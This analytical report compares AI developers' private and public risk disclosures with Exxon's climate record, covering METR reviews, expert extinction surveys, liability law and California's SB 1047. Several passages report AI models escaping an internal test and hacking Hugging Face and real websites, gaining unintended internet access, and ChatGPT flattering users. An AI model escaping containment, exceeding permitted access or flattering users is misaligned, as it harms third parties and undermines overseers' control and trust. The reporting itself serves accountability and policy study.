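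The companies could not veto this report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company, including one with something terrible to hide, could have left without the public learning of it until it approved the release of its information. METR also admits that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

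METR's access and the companies' control over its text varied between projects. The October entry in the table is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review of another part of Anthropic's August report.

| METR's publication in 2026 | What METR saw | What the companies could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
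| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and private information from four companies | Redact or anonymise their own information, or leave silently | Removed some supporting detail, but little that METR thought important |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any of it | Redacted nothing |
| Review of the section on automated research, 5 November | Anthropic's private risk report and much other private data | Redact private information | METR described any redactions that mattered |
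| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Internal test scores, training data and interviews | Redact private information | Removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it, and it made its heaviest cuts to the study for which it gave the deepest access. A low number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because METR may have seen nothing that the company wanted to hide.

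xAI, the developer Elon Musk founded, took no part in the Frontier Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, Musk said some months before the August report that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. A company that makes few formal assessments of danger also has few private findings to contradict in public. Under the oil comparison it would look better than Anthropic, which is a serious flaw in using the gap between private and public statements as the only test. What a developer chooses not to find out matters as well.

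### Failures the companies reported themselves

OpenAI announced in July 2026, without waiting for a leak, that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. It would have struggled to keep the attack quiet, though, because the victim was another company. METR later published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the incident. Mowshowitz argues that most of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of what the models were trying to do, and that it included damage to the company's training process.

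The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records on a large scale. The company found that in one of its tests the AI had gained unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents it had hacked real websites. Anthropic had not noticed any of this when it happened, but reported it in August. Its openness is more impressive than OpenAI's because it made the discovery in its own files. The episode also shows that a developer can be unaware of what its own models have done, and so can fail to disclose a problem without hiding it.

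The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls a different disclosure the most serious in the August report. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for the next eleven months the filters did not run on conversations with contractors. The public heard about the safeguard in 2025 but learned of the gap only in August 2026, four months after Anthropic closed it. For part of the time before that disclosure, Anthropic did not know about the gap itself. Only its silence after finding out resembles Exxon's conduct.

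Other admissions in the August report were less dramatic but also unflattering. Anthropic had trained a model directly on examples of bad behaviour during one full-scale training run, and had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources work without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, wrote that this one changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to. He added the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The independent trust that helps govern Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the report, but had not.

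Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, a system somewhat more capable than its best public model. The company used Model 2 heavily for its own work and did not plan to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models might act against human intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

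On one test, Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8% of a set of difficult problems from Anthropic's past research, compared with 50.3% for the best public model at the time. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A company that wanted to avoid alarm would suppress figures like these.

### What departing staff have said

A company can also control what outsiders learn by controlling its staff. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected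 this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although doing so was part of his job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule against sharing secrets and still apply it more harshly to a critic. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the three researchers went too far. But outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them which questions to ask, so the dismissals could reduce what METR learns even if OpenAI was within its rights. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had talked about the case had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. The thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter on the right to warn had worried about similar pressure.

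Two employees who resigned in the same period made more general accusations. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's complaint carries particular weight because he knew how OpenAI decided what to tell the public. However, a company with a broken culture can still publish accurate reports, and neither man's warning is evidence that his employer concealed a specific danger.

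After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported this in *AISN #81* (2026). Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so his view is compatible with the company's risk report, which covers only existing models. A reader of that report could still be far less worried than Hubinger, who is in charge of much of the relevant research. He gave his estimate in public and kept his job, whereas Roger Cohen's 1981 warning that Exxon's plans might prove catastrophic stayed in an internal memo.

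### OpenAI's old emails and its economic research

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, made some of its founders' private correspondence public. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous person might otherwise use its work to build something unsafe. Until then, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

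These emails are evidence against the view that the founders invented the danger as advertising, since they expressed the same fear to one another before they had anything to sell. The emails also show that OpenAI's public promise of openness was partly a recruiting tool that its own scientists expected to abandon. In later testimony for the case, Sutskever discussed a memo in which he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", which is a reason to be careful with Altman's assurances. But an accusation about how an executive treated his colleagues is weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI's models were, and the early emails predate all the models now in dispute.

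The accusation closest to the tobacco and oil cases is about jobs. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, told colleagues in a parting message that his team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. The company disputed this and said it had expanded its economic research. WIRED established that some staff saw pressure to be selective, but it did not produce a finished study that OpenAI had buried. If the staff were right, OpenAI applied a double standard by speaking openly about a future catastrophe while growing cautious about a harm that its customers and their employees might soon notice.

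### How this differs from Exxon's record

Supran and Oreskes counted how often ExxonMobil accepted human-caused warming in its internal documents and in its advertorials, and found a wide gap between the two. Nobody has made a similar count for an AI developer. It would be difficult because a single document can be both candid and misleading. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model and listed embarrassing failures, but also gave a misleadingly firm answer about the pace of research.

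The clearest contradiction in Anthropic's case also differs in kind from Mobil's. Mobil's advertisements reported the scientists' uncertainty but left out their best estimate, so readers thought the experts knew less than they did. Anthropic's public report gave the best estimate without saying how uncertain it was, so readers thought the company was more clearly below its threshold than it was. Both omissions were reassuring. But Anthropic's private wording became public within twelve weeks, while the Exxon memos took more than thirty years. The wording came out only because Anthropic had let METR read it and had not blocked its publication.

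The information Anthropic withholds is harder for outsiders to replace than Exxon's climate research was. No university can measure how fast Anthropic's unreleased models are improving. A policymaker who distrusted Exxon in 1985 could have asked a climatologist, while one who distrusted Anthropic in October 2026 could ask METR, but METR's answer was missing most of its supporting evidence.

Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. That would largely answer the company's stated objection, because a committee can review commercial secrets in private without passing them to competitors. If members of Congress found that the redacted evidence matched METR's summary, the public would have more reason to trust later summaries, and Congress could make the same demand of developers that have never let METR compare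 their private and public reports.

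## What counts as knowing a risk, in science and in law

Even if members of Congress read every redacted page of Anthropic's files, they might still disagree about whether the company knew of a grave danger. Exxon had a temperature curve, while an AI developer that believes its product might kill everyone has a percentage that somebody reached by judgement, and a respected colleague may put it five times higher. But courts have long dealt with partly known dangers, and most of their definitions of knowledge require much less than an accurate forecast.

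### Temperature curves and extinction estimates

Exxon's scientists started from the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat, assumed a path for emissions and calculated how far temperatures would rise. Decades later, Supran and colleagues compared the projections with measured temperatures, which nobody could do in 1982. The forecasts counted as knowledge then because they followed from a mechanism that scientists could test in a laboratory, and because independent models produced nearly the same results.

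The scientists had less evidence about the harm warming would cause than about the warming itself. When Roger Cohen warned his colleagues of a catastrophe, he was judging a disaster that nobody had seen, as AI researchers do when they estimate the chance of extinction. The contrast between the two industries is therefore sharp for predictions of warming but much weaker for predictions of its consequences.

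The most quoted recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote on X in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post but then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which would be far more alarming. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

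Other insiders give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Some of the spread in estimates exists because these people are answering different questions, but they still disagree considerably.

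Waiting will do little to settle disagreements about the risk of extinction. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If it happens, nobody will be left to compare their forecasts. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the second person by a factor of only 1.1, because they gave survival a 99% chance and the first person gave it 90%.

### What surveys of experts have found

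The research project AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest survey, from 2024, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was at least 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year earlier, 1,321 researchers answered one wording of the question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. Different wording may explain part of the rise in the median between the two years.

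The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members, who come from industry, academia and policy. In the May and June 2026 round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a lower bar than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in successive rounds. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025.

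| Survey | Event | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 (1,580 respondents) | The same | At least 10% (median) |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 (339 experts when founded) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% (median) |
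| Delphi study, 2025 (272 experts) | Catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The panel's experts put the chance of a major harm event at 62%, and the chance that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031 at 25%. Together these give roughly a 16% chance of one by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi experts gave each of 18 risks an over 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though their definition required far more deaths. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the risks overlap, and some, such as unemployment, could cost $100 billion without any single disaster. Even so, two surveys of specialists less than a year apart leave it unclear whether a catastrophe by about 2030 is unlikely or almost expected.

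Survey answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When *Views on AI Existential Risk* put a question adapted from the 2023 survey to people attending a Harvard event on the subject, their median answer was between 40 and 60%. In a 2022 tournament among 169 experts and forecasters, specialists in existential risk gave AI a median 4.75% chance of causing extinction by 2100, Shendruk reports. Answers in nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75%.

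### Forecasts that people can score

Predictions about what AI will be able to do, by contrast, can be checked within months. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

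Todd's own forecast was too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

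Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* rates forecasters more favorably than Todd does. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 points. The two assessments are compatible because much of what Todd scored extended into 2026.

Forecasts of AI progress affect forecasts of catastrophe, although an executive who was right about mathematics scores may still be wrong about extinction. The panel's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If we assume for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, and *p* is the probability of rapid progress, their overall estimate is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) per cent. Someone who raises *p* from 20% to 60% after reading Todd should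 then raise the chance of catastrophe from 3.6% to 6.8%. The company leaders' better record on speed is therefore some reason to take their worry more seriously, though the 2% and the 10% are judgements.

### Whether a belief can create a duty

Shendruk calls an extinction estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. Airlines can estimate the chance of a crash from a century of flights, but there is no such record for extinction, and the average of many hunches is still a hunch. On this view, nobody knew the risk, and a developer that kept its staff's estimates private would be hiding opinions, not research results like those Exxon had.

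Hubinger's 10% is not a measurement, but AI developers do have evidence relevant to the risk of extinction. They have records of models escaping tests and of safeguards failing, and they hold more of these records than anyone else. The records are not enough to establish a probability of extinction.

The main reply is that a duty can arise from a belief that falls well short of knowledge. Imagine a car maker whose chief engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the brakes on a new model will fail. She has no failure data, because the car is new. Her uncertainty is a reason to test the brakes, not to keep quiet and start selling, and buyers are entitled to hear about her worry in the meantime. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose senior staff think there is a 10% chance of disaster has a duty to investigate and to disclose what it finds.

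Hubinger published his own estimate online, so on this point Anthropic compares well with Exxon. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week, saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, that would resemble the gap between private and public views at Exxon, but this is the account of one former employee. The evidence behind Hubinger's estimate matters more than the estimate itself, because other people can check it.

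In some cases, a company's legal duty depends on what it ought to have known, not only on what its leaders believed. If the duty depended only on belief, a company whose leaders never worried about a risk would owe nobody anything.

### How courts decide what a company knew

American law has no single test. The standard depends on the kind of claim, and details differ between states.

| Standard | What the accuser must prove | What might count as proof against an AI developer |
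|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | The company knew its statement was untrue | A test result that contradicts a public assurance |
| Recklessness | It was aware of a serious risk and went ahead regardless | Warnings that managers read before a release |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful company would have acted differently | Routine safety tests that it skipped |
| Failure to warn | It knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning | A foreseeable danger to users that it left out of its warnings |

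In English law, an honest belief can be a defence to fraud. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had told investors in a prospectus that the company had the right to run steam trams. It needed official consent, which the directors assumed was a formality, and it didn't get it. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud, because fraud required a false statement that the speaker knew to be false, did not believe, or made without caring whether it was true. The next year, Parliament changed the law so that directors also needed reasonable grounds for what they said in a prospectus. An executive who sincerely says that AI is safe would have a good defence to fraud under the rule in *Derry*, but a weaker defence where the law requires reasonable grounds.

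Negligence law weighs the danger against the burden of avoiding it. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is at fault if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. With about eight billion people alive, Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives. If that estimate is a thousand times too high, the expected loss is still 800,000 lives, and under Hand's test almost any safety test or disclosure would be worth the burden.

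Hand's formula then justifies nearly any precaution, since even an unsupported one-in-a-million fear of extinction would outweigh the value of many ordinary businesses. Courts limit this by asking whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. The surveys help to establish that, but only in a general way, and they are little help in judging whether a particular release was careless. The formula makes a better case for light duties to investigate and report than for a ban.

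The most useful precedent on failure to warn comes from the asbestos industry. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, and said they had to keep up with the science and test their own products. Under a rule like this, an AI developer with no safety department would have to explain why it had not looked for a risk, and could not defend itself by showing that it had no record of one.

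### What the cases against oil companies have settled

New York lost the only case in which a state took ExxonMobil to trial over climate statements. Its attorney general accused the company of misleading investors about how it planned for future climate rules. ExxonMobil had described the price on carbon emissions that it assumed in its planning, but the state said the company's staff applied lower costs when evaluating many projects. The state sued under the Martin Act, a securities law that does not require proof of intent, and dropped its remaining fraud claims at the end of the trial.

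In December 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had failed to prove any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. The two carbon costs served different purposes, and the state called no investor who claimed to have been deceived. Lowering the standard of knowledge therefore does not help an accuser who can't point to a misleading statement that mattered to its audience. Ostrager stressed that this was a securities case, not a climate one. He did not rule on whether Exxon had misled the public about global warming, so the judgment does not clear the company of that.

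A more relevant case is the suit that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought against Exxon Mobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, over the costs of climate change. Their claims include nuisance and trespass. KUNC's *Boulder’s climate case gets its most consequential audience yet* (2026) reports that the case spent more than eight years in lower courts. *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 and that the Trump administration urged the justices to end the case. By early December the Court had not ruled.

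The dispute before the justices is mainly about whether federal law bars state claims over emissions that cross borders. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar suits go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). Many of those suits rely on the kind of evidence that Supran and Oreskes collected. If Boulder loses, no jury in its case will have weighed what Exxon Mobil knew. The oil companies' defence depends on how federal law treats air pollution, so an AI company could not simply reuse it, but a federal law that preempted state rules on AI might give the company a similar defence.

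### State laws written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer's sincere belief is not enough. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

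SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The forecasting panel's 62% was for an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. That forecast also counted military systems and faulty infrastructure, so it doesn't match the law's definition exactly. But experts find the kind of danger SB 53 covers much easier to foresee than extinction.

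The ban would do little to restrict estimates of extinction risk, because almost any number is reasonable when informed people give answers from nearly zero to over 95%. It would constrain statements about tests and safeguards more. For example, Anthropic failed to run its filters against biological weapons on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. If the company had claimed early that year that the filters covered every conversation, the claim would have been false, and its defence would have depended on whether it was reasonable not to have noticed the gap.

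Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress is a harder case for a prosecutor, because the company's central estimate was below a doubling and the doubt it left out concerned a tiny difference. SB 53 makes such a comparison easier to investigate. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what it removes.

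New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and lets the state sue over false statements. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic did not notice at the time that its models had hacked real websites, and a reporting deadline would not have required it to check for such incidents.

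Illinois's SB 315 partly addresses this problem. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find what the company overlooked, and managers who have received a critical audit can no longer plausibly say that they did not know. How much the audits help depends on what auditors may examine and whether they are free to criticize the company harshly.

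### Warnings to investors

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its October filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). US law requires companies that sell shares to disclose risks that might hurt the investment. These risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, while Meta's was 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

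These pages are weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe. Lawyers list remote dangers because a long list takes little effort and makes it harder for a disappointed investor to sue. The pages also focus on risks to shareholders. Anthropic warned that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, and named consequences including regulatory intervention and reputational harm. The filing does rule out the simplest version of the oil comparison, since a company that tells investors its product might end humanity isn't concealing the possibility.

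Under US securities law, investors who buy newly listed shares can sue over a materially misleading registration statement without proving that the company knew it was misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so a company can't leave out a possible disaster merely because it is unlikely.

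In *Omnicare* (2015), the Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The August report is a close fit. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was an honest opinion, but Anthropic left out that it thought a higher figure plausible. The same words in a prospectus would have carried much more legal risk.

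Warning that something could happen can also mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning of possible privacy failures without mentioning one it had found. This rule encourages corrections like Anthropic's November amendment to its prospectus, on the threshold for AI-accelerated research.

### The suits over ChatGPT

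The AI lawsuits most like the tobacco cases are about present harms. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the central allegation is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused their trust. The states say the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of lying about its safety. The suits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion in a settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

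OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August and wants states to make policy for the whole industry instead of singling out one company.

Phillips (2026) reports in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that the states are using consumer protection laws and accusing OpenAI of a reckless pursuit of profit. Many such laws allow a state to win by showing that a claim was likely to mislead consumers, whatever the company believed. Proof of what OpenAI knew would still matter, because it could raise the penalties and would support the accusation of recklessness.

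Private plaintiffs have made a more specific accusation about what OpenAI knew before releasing a model. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, alleged in August 2025 that the company had compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

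In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. It later admitted that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because other tests and users' reactions were good. This is better evidence of negligence than of knowledge, because the company had a warning but no specific test for flattery to follow it up. The testers' vague unease is far from proof that OpenAI knew the update would hurt anyone.

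A developer can also count harms of this kind, which it cannot do with extinction. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure does not show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, and the states would need evidence of that to prove injury. But OpenAI has the conversations and test results, and the states can ask a court to order their release. The tobacco companies' files became public in this way.

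## The fight over California's SB 1047

In May 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta promised governments that they would manage severe risks from their models. By August all three opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have turned much of that promise into law. Critics who accuse AI developers of contradictory lobbying cite this bill more than any other. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

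### What the bill required

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. No publicly released model was that large in July 2024, according to Wiener's open letter *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). The bill also covered companies that trained someone else's covered model further (fine-tuning), but only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the $100 million minimum would rise only with inflation.

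The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. Harm caused by information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

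Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the protocol, with secrets removed, and show the attorney general the full version on request. It then had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not use or release it if the risk was unreasonable. This rule applied even to models that a company used only in-house, like the Model 2 that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. From 2026 an outside auditor would check each developer every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

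If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The state could also sue for damages or ask a court to order a company to stop. When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols.

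The whistleblower rules protected staff, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who told the attorney general or the labour commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. This filled the gap that OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff had complained about in their June letter on the right to warn.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. Its main objection was that the state could fine a company for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted developers to write their own safety protocols and share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but a developer can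 train a model to refuse to help. Developers therefore had a duty, in its view, to look for such dangers and take reasonable steps against them.

Few industries volunteer for that much responsibility. But liability after a disaster is a poor deterrent against the largest ones, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

In August Wiener accepted many of the changes.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill contained |
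|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator | Dropped, but an existing agency could set binding rules for auditors |
| Action before any harm only over missing protocols, false statements or imminent danger | Main penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek a court order over any violation |
| The quality of a developer's protocol to count when a court judges its care | Included |
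| No mention of perjury or criminal penalties | Dropped |
| No rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | Dropped |
| A minimum of $10 million, or 10% of the original model's cost if higher, before fine-tuning counted | $10 million minimum |
| No identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power | Checks kept |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept |
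| Whistleblower rules for direct employees only | Contractors still covered |

The bill had also required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The legislature replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. He thought serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. His assessment was favourable, but he didn't explicitly ask Newsom to sign.

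Yew and Judge took Amodei's remark about not legislating too early from this letter, but the remark comes from his list of the bill's benefits. He added that the immature science was also a reason to push companies to invest in it, which the bill would do. Their argument fits the July letter better, because there Anthropic did oppose enforcement on the grounds that the field was young.

### What the other companies had promised

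In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic promised the White House that their models would undergo internal and external testing before release. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, those four and Elon Musk's xAI were among 16 companies that promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The 16 also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, Senator Wiener's office said the bill "codifies commitments" that the largest companies had already made.

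This is a fair description of the testing and the protocols, but not of the 72-hour deadline, the yearly audits or the penalties. A company could keep its Seoul promise and still object to those parts, but OpenAI did not object to them specifically.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments, to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the goal of safe development but argued that the federal government should deal with weapons of mass destruction because they were a matter of national security. He said states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understood the subject. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will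 slow innovation* (2024). Kwon did mention the safety protocols and the board that would help oversee them, but he objected to a state enforcing such rules, not to what they required.

Sam Altman had taken a different tone in the Senate in May 2023. He called regulation essential and said it was vital for AI companies to meet safety requirements including "internal and external testing prior to release and publication of evaluation results", as the Office of Senator Warren (2024) later reminded him. He also suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. SB 1047 was milder, since it required no licence and let developers keep their detailed test results out of public view.

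Altman was talking to Congress about federal law, so OpenAI could prefer a single national rule without contradicting him. But the federal bills that Kwon cited as evidence of progress were no substitute for SB 1047, because none would have required OpenAI to test anything. As he described them, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing and a third paid for AI education. SB 1047 would also have yielded to any federal law that preempted it, so OpenAI could have backed it as a stopgap.

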